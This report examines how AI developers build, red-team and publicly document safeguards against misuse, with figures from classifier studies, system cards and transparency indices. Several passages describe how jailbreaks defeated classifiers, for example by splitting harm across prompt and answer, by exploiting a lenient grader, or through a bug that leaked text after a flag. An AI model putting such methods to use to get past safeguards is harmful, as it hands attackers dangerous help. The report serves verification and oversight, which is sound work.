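# Transparency and outside verification of AI developers' safeguards against misuse

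## What misuse safeguards are and what there is to verify

A misuse safeguard is a measure that the developer of an artificial intelligence (AI) model takes to stop people from using the model for harm. The models concerned are general-purpose large language models, which answer written requests, write software and increasingly carry out tasks on a computer by themselves. Developers aim their strongest safeguards mostly at cyberattacks and at biological and chemical weapons, where a capable model could give people skills they would otherwise lack.

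The public cannot see most of these safeguards. A user gets an answer or a refusal and usually cannot tell which part of the system produced it, how often that part fails, or whether it was running last week. Customers, governments and researchers who want to know more have to rely on the developer's documents, their own tests of the public product, or whatever further access the developer grants.

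Safeguards mattered less while developers could argue that their models were too weak to be dangerous. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, distinguishes two ways of arguing that a release is safe. A developer can test the model on tasks that stand in for the skills a serious attack needs, and poor performance is evidence that the model lacks the ability. Once the model does well, the argument has to rest on safeguards. Leading developers reached that point in mid-2025, according to *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, a post from AI Lab Watch, a project that tracks the companies' safety practices. Between May and August, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI each said that its most powerful model might have dangerous biological capabilities and cited safeguards in response.

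By September 2026 the same reasoning supported releasing a much stronger model. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) placed GPT-6 Astra at the Critical level of cyber ability in the company's safety framework, its published policy on which capabilities call for which safeguards. With the right tools, a model at this level can find unknown flaws in well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI judged the safeguards sufficient for release, and two days later its *Safety overview* (2026) announced Astra as the most capable model the company had ever broadly deployed. A safeguard failure matters much more for Astra than for a weak model, because the person who got past the safeguard may have a model that can carry out such attacks.

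### The path of one harmful request

Suppose a person with no background in computer security opens an account with an AI assistant and asks it to write ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes the layers of safeguards that a hypothetical developer would apply to such a request. Real developers describe much the same layers.

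The request first meets a safeguard classifier, a separate model that reads prompts or answers and flags or blocks those it scores as harmful. Here it should block the prompt and log the event. If it misses, the request reaches the assistant, which has gone through refusal training: the developer has shown it harmful requests with refusals as the right answers and rewarded it for declining. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose founders include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, points out that current refusal training changes a model's behavior but leaves its capabilities in place. That is why a refusal can fail. A jailbreak is a technique for getting past safeguards, and a universal jailbreak works across a wide range of harmful requests. If developers push refusal training too far, the model also declines ordinary medical questions.

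If the assistant does write the ransomware, another classifier checks the request and the answer together and can block the answer. After a block, some systems end the session, while the one described in Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) passes the request to a less capable model.

A single blocked request is weak evidence of bad intent, since the user may be a student or a novelist, so developers also monitor accounts. In the scheme described by Clymer and colleagues, repeated suspicious requests lead to a temporary suspension, then to a warning and a ban, and in the worst cases a human reviewer reports the user to the authorities. An identity check makes it harder for a banned user to open a new account. Developers also review past use for patterns that no single message would show.

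Finally, a developer can withhold some abilities from the general public. Professional security testers do much of what attackers do, so a safeguard that stops attackers also stops the testers. Developers therefore offer vetted customers a version with fewer restrictions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the report on capabilities, risks and safeguards released with Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, describes the two as one model with different levels of safeguards. Sometimes a developer restricts access to the whole model. AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported that Google withheld Gemini 4 Argon from the public at its launch. When access is restricted, it is less important for an outsider to check how well the model refuses and much more important to check how carefully the developer vets its customers.

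All of these layers depend on the developer running the model on computers it controls. Anyone with a copy of the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, can easily disable the safeguards, whether the developer published the weights or someone stole them.

### How a developer builds a classifier

Developers rely heavily on classifiers when they argue that their safeguards work, and many of the published numbers come from these classifiers, so it helps to understand how they are built.

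Safeguards start with a written policy on what to block. Anthropic's July 2026 cybersecurity policy sorts requests into four groups: prohibited uses such as ransomware, high-risk uses that attackers and professional testers share, low-risk uses that mostly help defenders, and benign uses such as debugging. Anthropic wants the classifier to block requests to write exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw) as well as ransomware, although a hired tester may be entitled to an exploit. The tester differs from the attacker in identity and permission, which the text of a request seldom establishes.

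Next the developer turns the policy into training examples. People label conversations as harmful or harmless, or a language model writes synthetic ones from the rules. A model trained on these examples gives a text a score, roughly the probability that the text breaks the policy. One option that is quicker to set up is to ask an existing language model whether a text is harmful, but this gets expensive when every message needs checking. Another is to train a small "probe" that reads the assistant's internal computations. The Frontier Model Forum notes that probes cost little to run but generally need retraining for each new version of the assistant.

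The developer chooses a threshold, and the system blocks requests that score above it. A lower threshold catches more harm but also stops more innocent users. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a deliberate "safety margin", in which the company sets the classifier to block some requests that are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones get through and a minor jailbreak reaches only the harmless material in the margin.

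The next step is red-teaming, in which people or programs try to make the safeguard fail. The developer adds what they find to the training data and continues to do so after release; the hypothetical developer in Clymer and colleagues updates its models every 24 hours. A developer can also start again from the rules, as Anthropic did for its biology classifier in the summer of 2026. It rewrote the rules, asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, made new training data, retrained the classifier and checked the result. A test result for one version of a classifier therefore may not hold for the next.

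### What the figures mean

Recall is the share of harmful cases that a classifier catches. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it wrongly flags. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are actually harmful. Precision depends on the other two rates and on how common the harm is, so when harm is rare, a classifier can have low precision despite high recall and a low false-positive rate.

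Suppose an assistant handles 10 million conversations, 100 of which are harmful, and the classifier has a recall of 95% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

| | Harmful | Harmless | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 95 | about 10,000 | about 10,095 |
| Not flagged | 5 | about 9,989,900 | about 9,989,905 |
| All | 100 | 9,999,900 | 10,000,000 |

The classifier catches 95 of the 100 harmful conversations. It also flags one in a thousand of the almost 10 million harmless ones, or about 10,000. Its precision is 95 divided by 10,095, or 0.9%, so fewer than 1 flag in 100 is correct. A developer might accept this if a flag only blocks an answer. But it could hardly ban every flagged user, and a human reviewer would have to read about 10,000 harmless conversations to find the 95 harmful ones.

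A developer can easily make any one of these numbers look good. A classifier that flags everything has perfect recall, and one that flags nothing has a false-positive rate of zero and would be 99.999% accurate in the example above. The overall share of conversations flagged also reveals little about how well a classifier works. If recall fell from 95% to 5% and the false-positive rate stayed the same, the total number of flags would drop only from about 10,095 to about 10,005. An outsider who saw only that total would notice almost no change, even though the classifier would miss 95 harmful conversations instead of 5.

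A published trigger rate can be mistaken for a false-positive rate. Anthropic said that Fable 5 falls back to a weaker model in under 5% of sessions, a figure that appears in Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*. SecurityBrief quoted a practitioner who took this for a false-positive rate of roughly 5% and had seen far more wrongful flags in testing. The figure and the practitioner's observation can both be correct, because the figure counts all flags, including correct ones, and averages over all users, most of whom never mention a software flaw. People also disagree about what counts as a false positive. A legitimate tester whose exploit request is blocked will call that a false positive, while under Anthropic's policy the classifier worked as intended.

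Changes over time are also hard to interpret. Anthropic reported an 85% fall in biology-related fallbacks after its August 2026 update, but gave no recall figure and said only that the new classifier would still generally trigger on harmful content. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* claimed 60% fewer false positives in cybersecurity, and attributed part of the drop to a rule change that allowed users to search for software vulnerabilities. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's own set of cyber jailbreak tests, against 59% for the previous model. The comparison is useful, but the result depends on which jailbreaks OpenAI chose, and the announcement gave no matching figure for refusals of harmless requests.

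### Five claims, and the evidence each would need

A developer that says its safeguards prevent misuse may be claiming that a safeguard exists, that it covers the stated harms, that it withstands determined attackers, that it reduces risk enough, or that it is still running as described. Evidence for one claim is often weak evidence for the next.

To show that a safeguard exists, a developer has to describe it specifically enough for someone to check, and then give them access to the records or software that confirm it. A blocked request on the public product shows little more than that something blocked it. In 2025 AI Lab Watch complained that xAI reported "filters" against weapons-related abuse without saying what the word meant, which leaves very little to verify.

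Checking a safeguard's coverage requires the written policy and a set of test requests that fairly represents the routes to harm. *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, advises developers to begin by turning a usage rule into a requirement. For example, the rule that users may not use the model for malicious cyberattacks becomes a requirement that safeguards prevent them from doing so, preferably with a statement of which attackers the developer has in mind. An outsider can then check whether the tests match the requirement, since a classifier's excellent results on biological weapons may have no bearing on how well it handles chemical ones.

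A red team's failure to find a universal jailbreak is stronger evidence that a safeguard withstands determined attackers after thousands of hours than after an afternoon, so a report of the result needs to include the testers' skill, time, pay and level of access. Clymer and colleagues would have the developer record how many harmful requests each tester got answered against the time they spent, and they require testers who are on average more competent than the novices they stand in for. Successful attacks also differ in how much they matter. The Frontier Model Forum published a draft scale for rating jailbreaks in November 2026. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* describes the scale as rating a jailbreak on what it adds to an attacker's existing tools, how many kinds of attack it opens up, and how easy it is to deploy and to discover. The Forum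 advised against relying on the scale while it was still taking comments.

The claim that risk is now low enough is the hardest to support, because it depends on how people outside the system behave. Clymer and colleagues propose a calculation to support it. The developer first estimates how a novice's chance of causing large-scale harm grows with time spent using an assistant without safeguards. It then adds the time the red team needed to get past the safeguards, so that each level of success takes the novice longer. Combining this with an estimate of how long novices would keep trying gives the risk with safeguards in place. The developer subtracts the risk that would exist without the assistant, and compares the remaining risk, which the release adds, with a limit fixed beforehand. The method usefully makes the assumptions explicit, but several of the inputs are experts' judgements about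 people who have not yet tried anything, and an outsider can check the arithmetic much more easily than those judgements. The calculation needs both pre-mitigation results, from tests of the model with its safeguards off, and post-mitigation results, from tests with them on.

A sound case that safeguards work goes out of date as jailbreaks spread and developers retrain classifiers and move thresholds. It may also not cover every product, since a safeguard that runs on one may be missing from another. In 2025, AI Lab Watch thought some companies' safeguards were adequate if enabled, but could not tell whether they were always on. Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that its generally released models ship with real-time classifiers, while outside cyber evaluators and some early-access partners get reduced safeguards. The statement "the model has classifiers" is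 therefore less true for some users than for others. To show that a safeguard is still running as described, a developer would need logs, a change history and repeated tests for each way of reaching the model.

Checking such claims can mean several activities. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses "verification" for confirming whether a specific claim is true, for example by inspecting logs to see whether the classifier read every message last month. It uses "evaluation" for measuring or analysing the properties of a system or the organisation behind it, for example by writing 500 new harmful requests and counting how many the classifier catches. The audits it proposes do both. An auditor independent of the company uses non-public information to check the company's statements and judge its practice against a standard. Audits can differ greatly in how much they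 take on trust, and the paper proposes four AI Assurance Levels to distinguish them. According to the paper, auditors also need a meaningful standard to audit against. Without one, an auditor could confirm that a classifier has 95% recall but have no agreed basis for saying whether that is enough.

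## What developers publish about building and testing safeguards

Most of what outsiders know about misuse safeguards comes from research papers and system cards. The papers describe particular safeguards, usually in enough detail for other specialists to build something similar, but customers may never have received the version described. System cards cover the products on sale, but they describe safeguards more briefly, alongside topics as varied as medical advice and the protection of teenagers.

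The industry's joint report on mitigations, published by the Frontier Model Forum, covers refusal training, classifiers, access controls, attempts to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model, and help for outside defenders, such as early-warning systems. Developers can filter dangerous material out of the training data, but the biology that helps an attacker also helps a vaccine researcher, and users can supply missing knowledge in the prompt. Methods for erasing knowledge after training may be easy to reverse. According to the Forum, developers therefore rely more heavily on safeguards that operate once a model is in use, and most of the published evidence concerns those. The Forum mostly describes its members' practices in general, so readers who want to check one company need that company's own documents.

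### From written rules to a classifier

Anthropic has published the fullest account of how a developer trains a safeguard classifier. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that starts with a "constitution", a plain-language list of what the classifier should block and what it should allow. For chemical weapons, the constitution lists acquiring and purifying restricted chemicals as harmful and explaining high-school chemistry as harmless. Without the harmless entries, the classifier would block far more innocent questions.

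A language model without refusal training then writes requests across all the categories, together with harmful and harmless answers. Another model removes any refusals. The team multiplies these examples by translating them, rewording them and applying known jailbreak techniques, so that the classifier trains on many forms of the same harmful request. A language model also generates new attacks from descriptions of old ones. Finally, the team adds ordinary harmless conversations, which Anthropic collected from contractors rather than from its customers.

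The team trains two classifiers on this material. One checks the whole prompt, and the other checks the answer as the assistant writes it, without access to the prompt. After every token (a word or part of a word), the second classifier estimates the chance that the finished answer will be harmful, and the system stops the answer if the estimate passes the threshold. The system cannot take back words the user has already seen, so the classifier has to detect harm early. For this reason, the team gives every unfinished answer in training the same label as the finished one.

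The team set the thresholds by trying many combinations and keeping the one that caught the most jailbreaks while wrongful refusals stayed below fixed limits. One limit was 0.5 percentage points of extra refusals on longer conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot exchanges. Sharma and colleagues left out some details of the method for security reasons.

### Two systems with separate results

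The best-known results from this work come from two systems. The first was a prototype that Anthropic invited 405 people to attack through HackerOne, a company that runs searches for security flaws. About 183 of them actively took part. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, and the testers had to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They knew how the system worked, and for most of the programme they could resubmit after learning which of their answers had counted.

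Sharma and colleagues estimate that the testers spent 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval: 3,242 to 7,417). Their summary gives a more cautious "over 3,000 hours", which matches the lower end of that interval. They worked from usage logs and calibrated against the testers' own reports of their hours, so the estimate may be too high.

Testers submitted 113 reports, and none contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. Nine contained answers to more than six questions at that level. No report contained fully detailed answers to more than five questions, and the most successful tester got six across all their reports. The most severe reports mostly exploited the automated grader, which gave credit for very long answers and for technical detail of little use to an attacker. The scores therefore overstate some of the partial successes.

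This prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, so it was unusable as a product. Anthropic then built a second system with smaller classifiers and a much longer list of harmless topics, and limited it to chemical weapons. It tested this system on 5,681 machine-generated jailbreak attempts of kinds absent from the training data. The share that succeeded fell from 86% with refusal training alone to under 5% with the classifiers. On a random sample of 5,000 real conversations, refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, though the rise was more noticeable for questions about chemistry. The classifiers increased the computation needed to produce answers by 23.7%.

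No single tested system produced both "no universal jailbreak in 3,000 hours" and "0.38% more refusals." Anthropic came closest to testing for both in one system when it applied the improved method to rules like the prototype's. That version wrongly refused about 1.74% of real traffic, and it resisted a sample of the testers' prompts better than the prototype had. However, the testers had written those prompts to beat the prototype, and they might have found other ways past the new version.

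The same sample of prompts provides a rare measure of how much each layer contributes. About 16% of the prompts succeeded against a model with no safeguards. This figure is low, probably because testers had softened the questions to get past the classifiers. Refusal training reduced it to 14%, the input classifier to 2%, and both classifiers together to 0.5%. For that model, refusal training did little against people who were trying to get around it, and the classifiers accounted for most of the reduction. Developers have since changed how they train models to refuse, so the proportions may be different now.

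### The 2026 successor

Further testing at Anthropic exposed a weakness in the 2025 design, which used one classifier to read the prompt and another to read the answer. Attackers could produce exchanges in which neither the prompt nor the answer looked harmful by itself. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the two classifiers with an "exchange classifier" that reads the answer together with the prompt.

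This was more robust but took 50% more compute to run, so the team then used a small classifier to screen all traffic and sent only the suspicious exchanges to a larger one. In the final version, the first classifier is a probe that passes on about 5.5% of traffic. For those exchanges, the system adds the two scores, weighting the probe's at 0.55 and the larger classifier's at 0.45.

Paid testers attacked every version, this time with eight target questions. An attack counted as a "high-risk vulnerability" if it got answers to at least six of the questions, each with at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give.

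| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Per thousand attempts | Computing cost (2025 design = 100) | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0089 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage screening | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Final version with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

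The cost saving is large, and it matters because a developer is more likely to run a cheap safeguard on every conversation. The gain in robustness is less certain. At the two-stage system's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 1.7 discoveries on average, and chance alone would produce one or none nearly half the time. Even at the 2025 design's rate, this would happen about 12% of the time. These calculations treat the attempts as independent, but one tester may send thousands of variations on a single idea, so the true uncertainty is greater. Anthropic also changed the questions and the payment scheme partway through the series.

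Cunningham and colleagues compare the final system's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% from the first study. But their rebuilt version of the 2025 design refused only 0.073%, so most of the apparent improvement comes from other differences between the studies. The two intermediate systems refused less traffic than the final one.

The first row of the table also shows that a good result can quickly go out of date. Nobody found a universal jailbreak in the original prototype. In the version of that design tested for the second study, four attacks got the model to answer every question at half detail, after an average of 27 hours' work by the testers' own count. Anthropic had set this version to refuse far less than the prototype did, which may explain part of the difference.

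In 569,000 attempts on the two-stage system, no paid tester found a single jailbreak that got full answers to all the questions. According to a footnote, however, expert testers outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks, using substantial effort and automated tools. The number of hours or attempts is therefore a poor guide to what more skilled attackers could achieve. Anthropic's published result for the final version, after an estimated 1,736 hours of testing, comes from the same kind of programme.

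A successful jailbreak may also make the model worse at the task. Cunningham and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4 a set of difficult science questions, and it answered 74.2% correctly. Its score fell to 32.3% under one jailbreak and 49% under another. Someone using a jailbroken model to make a weapon would get many more wrong answers, but the gap between the two jailbreaks' scores suggests that attackers could find one that reduces accuracy less.

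### From the first safety reports to the Astra card

In 2025, developers began to include detailed arguments about safeguards in their system cards. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3, a stricter level of protection in its safety framework, because it could not rule out that the model would give meaningful help with weapons of mass destruction. OpenAI made a similar decision two months later for ChatGPT agent.

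In August 2025, AI Lab Watch judged that both companies, especially Anthropic, had published reasonable outlines of their plans and decent evidence that their safeguards were robust, though neither had made a complete case. Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Deep Think contained almost nothing about safeguards and did not state that classifiers blocked harmful answers. xAI reported that its models answered 0% of harmful requests, or 1% under a jailbreak, before its filters were applied. AI Lab Watch doubted these figures because the model did not refuse direct questions about making a nerve agent. It acknowledged, however, that xAI might have intended its safeguards to be narrow.

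OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) goes into much more detail. OpenAI calls the part on safeguards a public summary of an internal Safeguards Report, which the company's leadership used to decide that the safeguards were sufficient for release. Outside readers therefore do not see all the evidence for that decision.

According to the card, a fast classifier first checks whether a conversation concerns biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. If it does, a second model reasons about where the answer falls in OpenAI's list of threats and blocks the answer if the risk is high. Cunningham and colleagues quote a 2025 OpenAI document that describes a similar first stage, so this stage has lasted through several models. In higher-risk uses, OpenAI also monitors the assistant's internal activity and can pause an answer while another check runs.

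For biology, OpenAI reports the model's own refusals, without the other layers of safeguards. Astra handled 99.8% of the most severe requests safely, up from 94.3% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. On requests with both legitimate and harmful uses, the figure rose from 91.1% to 97.0%. Refusals of harmless requests doubled, from 1.1% to 2.2%. OpenAI fairly calls this a slight regression, though biologists will notice it more than the general public.

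SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, tested a version of Astra with safeguards on, using its own set of requests, and got less favourable results than OpenAI. That version refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for the previous model, and answered 95.3% of the harmless ones, down from 99%. The direction of change matches OpenAI's own results, but about one in six harmful requests got through, far more than in OpenAI's test of the model alone. The gap shows how much a refusal rate depends on who writes the requests, though the two organisations may have drawn the line between harmful and harmless in different places. SecureBio also noted in its review of the previous model that answers which get through vary in how dangerous they are.

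For cybersecurity, the most useful comparison uses ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Astra scored 100% in OpenAI's capability test, although OpenAI suspects that the model had seen some of the flaws in training. When testers used previously reported jailbreaks against the model with its safeguards on, none produced a qualifying attack. However, OpenAI's search for new techniques found more jailbreaks that got past the safeguards and obtained help with writing exploits, and the company added defences against them. This comes closer to a before-and-after test than most results in the card.

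The card also compares ordinary access with Daybreak Blue, OpenAI's programme for vetted defenders. With ordinary access, Astra completed 2.4% of requests to write a proof that a software flaw is exploitable, compared with 92% under Daybreak Blue. The safeguards clearly make a difference when people ask openly, but the result does not measure what happens when people try to deceive the system.

OpenAI reports that one portion of its automated red-teaming used an estimated 200,000 GPU-hours, counting only the model under attack. Four unnamed private red-teaming organisations also tested the safeguards and could see which stage had blocked each attempt. They found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria. OpenAI rates a jailbreak by whether it unlocks behaviour that the policy forbids and then by how much of the model's ability survives, so the finding does not rule out less serious jailbreaks.

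### What each developer discloses

The table shows what Anthropic and OpenAI have published in the documents above. For Google DeepMind and xAI, it shows the position in August 2025 as AI Lab Watch described it, and a dash marks a point its review did not cover.

| | Anthropic: two classifier papers, 2025–26 | OpenAI: Astra card, 2026 | Google DeepMind, August 2025 | xAI, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
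| Policy text | Published for the research systems | Partly: summary with examples | – | – |
| Source of training data | Partly: method, some details withheld | Partly: types of source | – | – |
| Threshold | Partly: the refusal rates it had to meet | Absent | – | – |
| Recall with false-positive rate | Published for the second 2025 system | Published for SecureBio's test; separate results for OpenAI's monitor | Absent | Absent |
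| Test set | Partly: size and construction | Partly: where the examples came from | – | – |
| Who tested | Published: number of testers and how Anthropic recruited them | Partly: SecureBio named, four organisations unnamed | – | No outside results |
| Results before and after safeguards | Published | Partly: selected tasks | Absent | Partly: refusals before filters |
| Changes since release | Partly: the successor paper | Partly: a log of edits to the card | – | – |

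Anthropic's column looks fullest because it includes research papers, but those papers predate Claude Fable 5.1, the model Anthropic offers for general use. Anthropic says extra safeguards restrict that model in biology and cybersecurity. When it rewrote its biology classifier in the summer of 2026, it published the fall in flags but no recall figure. A column limited to the classifiers now in use would have more gaps.

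A reader may also need several documents to understand one product. In an appendix on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, two cheaper models released after Astra, OpenAI refers readers to the previous generation's system card for a description of the two models' safeguards. Not every model with GPT-6 in its name has Astra's safeguards.

### Reproducing one figure

OpenAI announced that Astra refused 91.5% of cyber jailbreak requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This result is a good one to try to reproduce because the system card adds a fair amount of detail.

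1. Obtain the model in the same condition. OpenAI tested it without the classifiers that protect the public product, and the public cannot switch those off.
2. Obtain the same prompts. OpenAI had attacker models write them, with instructions to get past earlier GPT models. Half came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to produce Astra's training data. The description of the test gives neither the prompts nor their number.
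3. Run them in the same way. This means knowing how long the model could reason, which tools it had and how many answers OpenAI collected for each prompt.
4. Grade the answers. A reader would need the policy that defines unsafe help, the grading instructions, and a sample of graded answers to see how often the grader made mistakes.
5. Divide the number of refusals by the number of prompts, and calculate the margin of error.
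6. Run harmless security requests under the same settings, to see how much of the improvement comes from refusing everything that looks suspicious.

Outsiders can learn a little about the fifth step from the published figures. OpenAI gives a 95% confidence interval of 88.4% to 94.4% for Astra. For a share *p* measured on *n* independent prompts, such an interval extends about 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) on either side of *p*. With *p* = 0.915 and a margin of 0.03, *n* is about 330. The same calculation for GPT-5.6 Sol gives about 360. If each prompt counted once, about 30 of the 330 got past Astra, but an outsider cannot tell whether those answers would have helped anyone carry out an attack.

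OpenAI designed the prompts to jailbreak earlier models, and says that lower scores for those models are to be expected. The increase from 59% to 91.5% therefore reflects both real improvement and the choice of test. The prompts from the unfamiliar attacker help rule out the possibility that Astra had only learned to recognise the attacks in its training data.

A real attacker can also try again. If each attempt had a 91.5% chance of failing and the attempts were independent, ten attempts would all fail only 41% of the time. OpenAI ran a separate test in which attackers could adapt to the model's answers, and counted the model as successful only if it resisted every attempt. Astra also did better than earlier models on this test. Because OpenAI did not use these attackers in training, this result is probably better evidence of progress than the 91.5%.

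### How far the documents support the five claims

The best-supported claim in the documents is that a safeguard exists. OpenAI describes the parts of Astra's safeguards and the order in which they run in enough detail that an auditor with access to the system could check the description. Readers without that access still have to trust the company's description.

A chemist can check the published constitution for missing routes to a weapon, at least for the research system. OpenAI names its catastrophic cyber scenarios, which include an attack that spreads by itself through widely used software and a major intrusion into the financial system. It has shown its three detailed biological scenarios only to selected third parties. Outsiders can therefore judge the intended coverage for cyberattacks in outline, but they have much less information about the intended coverage for biology.

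The red-teaming results are evidence that safeguards withstand attack, and both companies published failures as well as successes. However, the strength of that evidence depends on the testers' skill. The universal jailbreaks that experts found in Anthropic's two-stage system show that a bounty programme can miss major weaknesses.

Published evidence that risk is low enough is more limited. Sharma and colleagues offer a simple model in which making a weapon takes several steps and an attacker needs help with each. Based on their most successful tester, they assume a 60% chance of a detailed answer at every step, and only partial information otherwise. The chance of getting detailed answers at all ten steps of a ten-step process is then 0.6^10, or about 0.6%. This calculation assumes that the steps are independent. A universal jailbreak violates this assumption, because an attacker who gets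 past the safeguards once can do so at every step. The paper presents the model as an illustration, and it should not count for much in a release decision.

Published documents are least informative about whether a safeguard is still running as described. During the 2025 test, one report seemed to contain a universal jailbreak. Anthropic found that the classifier had correctly flagged the harmful text, but a software error let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the flag. An accurate description of the classifier would not have revealed that error.

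OpenAI keeps a public log of changes to the Astra card, with six entries between 9 and 29 September 2026. They cover corrected health scores, revised tests of the model's conduct and newly added products. None records a change to the misuse safeguards. OpenAI runs a rapid-response programme to fix weaknesses as people find them, so the safeguards may well have changed in that time without an entry in the log.

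## Studies that compare what developers disclose

Developers choose their own tests and terms, so their system cards are hard to compare directly. Several research groups have tried to solve this by using one set of questions to assess many developers' documents. They found that the Anthropic and OpenAI documents are unusually detailed, and that most developers publish little or nothing about how well their safeguards work.

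### Results with and without safeguards

Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, argue that outsiders need both pre- and post-mitigation results to judge a release. The pre-mitigation result estimates what someone could do after getting past the safeguards or stealing the model. The post-mitigation result shows how well the safeguards work, though only against the attacks the testers tried. The two results can combine in four ways.

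| | The model reliably refuses dangerous requests | The model often answers them |
|---|---|---|
| Tests find no dangerous capabilities | Little risk, even if the developer publishes the weights | Release may be safe, but the next model will need better safeguards |
| Tests find dangerous capabilities | Release may be safe if the developer keeps the weights and protects them from theft | The developer needs stronger safeguards before any release |

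A high refusal rate is therefore compatible with both a weak model and a dangerous one.

Researchers at the AI safety organisation FAR.AI published the paper in March 2025. They read the disclosures of six developers, mostly about models from 2024, and gave no scores. They found that developers rarely evaluated a model both with and without safeguards, used inconsistent methods, and often reported results too vaguely to inform policy.

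OpenAI came closest to the study's standard, with detailed results for its o1 model before and after mitigation. Anthropic tested a "low-refusal" version of its models without saying how often that version still refused, and gave no post-mitigation results. Google said that Gemini 1.5 refused more often than earlier models but gave no rates. Meta summarized its weapons tests of Llama 3.1 in one sentence, which didn't make clear whether the safeguards were on. In Meta's cybersecurity tests, a model supposedly running "without guardrails" still refused some requests, so the tests may have understated its abilities. Alibaba published only a brief test of refusals on topics such as fraud and privacy, and DeepSeek published no safety evaluation of its V3 model.

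Bowen and colleagues want developers to give both sets of results to approved government bodies and tell the public at least whether a model crossed a stated threshold. By their definition, a pre-mitigation model should comply with every request it can help with. Some developers train helpfulness and refusal at the same time, so they would have to build a pre-mitigation version specially for testing.

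OpenAI and Anthropic have published more since then, but a later and larger study found that few other developers had done so. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) checked 13 companies against 100 indicators. It is the third edition of an index that began at Stanford in 2023. A company gets one point for each item of information it makes public, mostly about its flagship model as of May 2025. Two researchers scored each item independently and agreed on 89.4% of the items. Five of the indicators concern what the index calls model mitigations, and the published scores show which companies met each one.

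| What the company publishes | Companies that do so |
|---|---|
| A list of its mitigations | AI21 Labs, Amazon, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, IBM, OpenAI, Writer |
| Which risk each one addresses | AI21 Labs, Amazon, Anthropic, IBM, OpenAI |
| An evaluation of how well they work | Anthropic, IBM, OpenAI |
| The code and prompts to repeat that evaluation | None |
| Its protections against theft of the model | AI21 Labs, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Mistral, OpenAI, Writer |

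Alibaba, Meta, Midjourney and xAI met none of the five indicators. These cover risks in general, so a company can earn the points without publishing anything about cyberattacks or weapons.

The total scores are much less informative about safeguards. IBM scored 95 out of 100, Anthropic 46 and OpenAI 35, yet all three earned the same four points for mitigations. Many of the points that Anthropic and OpenAI missed were for training data, computing power and other resources, which account for 34 of the 100 indicators.

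The average total fell from 58 in 2024 to 40.69 in 2025, and Wan and colleagues conclude that transparency got worse. Some companies did stop publishing information they had released before. But the researchers had replaced 55 of the indicators, kept only 9 unchanged and made several of the others stricter, so the size of the fall is not a good measure of how much companies' behaviour changed.

### What safety frameworks promise

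Other studies compare developers' safety frameworks, which also cover models that do not exist yet. The AI Security Institute, the Frontier Model Forum and METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, have each analysed the elements these frameworks share. Their surveys describe the frameworks without scoring them.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), from the nonprofit SaferAI, scores 12 frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It gives a quotation and reasons for each of the 780 scores, so readers can check them. Anthropic had the highest overall score, 34%, and Cohere had the lowest, 8%. The median was 18%.

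The criteria describe an ideal framework in which the developer first states how much risk it will accept. It then chooses a measurable sign that a model is becoming dangerous, and a measurable standard that its safeguards must meet once that sign appears. It might promise that if a model passes a certain test of laboratory skills, its classifier will catch at least 99% of the harmful requests in a fixed test set. If the developer cannot meet the standard, it pauses development or release. An outsider with the right access could check whether the developer had kept such a promise.

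The actual frameworks are much vaguer. Every developer scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and many relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. Developers also tended to promise future safeguards rather than specify them in advance. The median score for risk treatment, the part that covers safeguards against misuse and theft, was 21%.

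Stelling and colleagues combined the best scores that any developer had earned on each criterion to see what was already achievable. The result was 54%, both overall and for risk treatment. A typical developer could therefore more than double its score by adopting what its competitors already do. They accept that low scores may be natural in a young field, and that some flexibility may be sensible while the methods are uncertain. They still conclude that the frameworks work better as internal planning tools than as a way for outsiders to hold developers to account.

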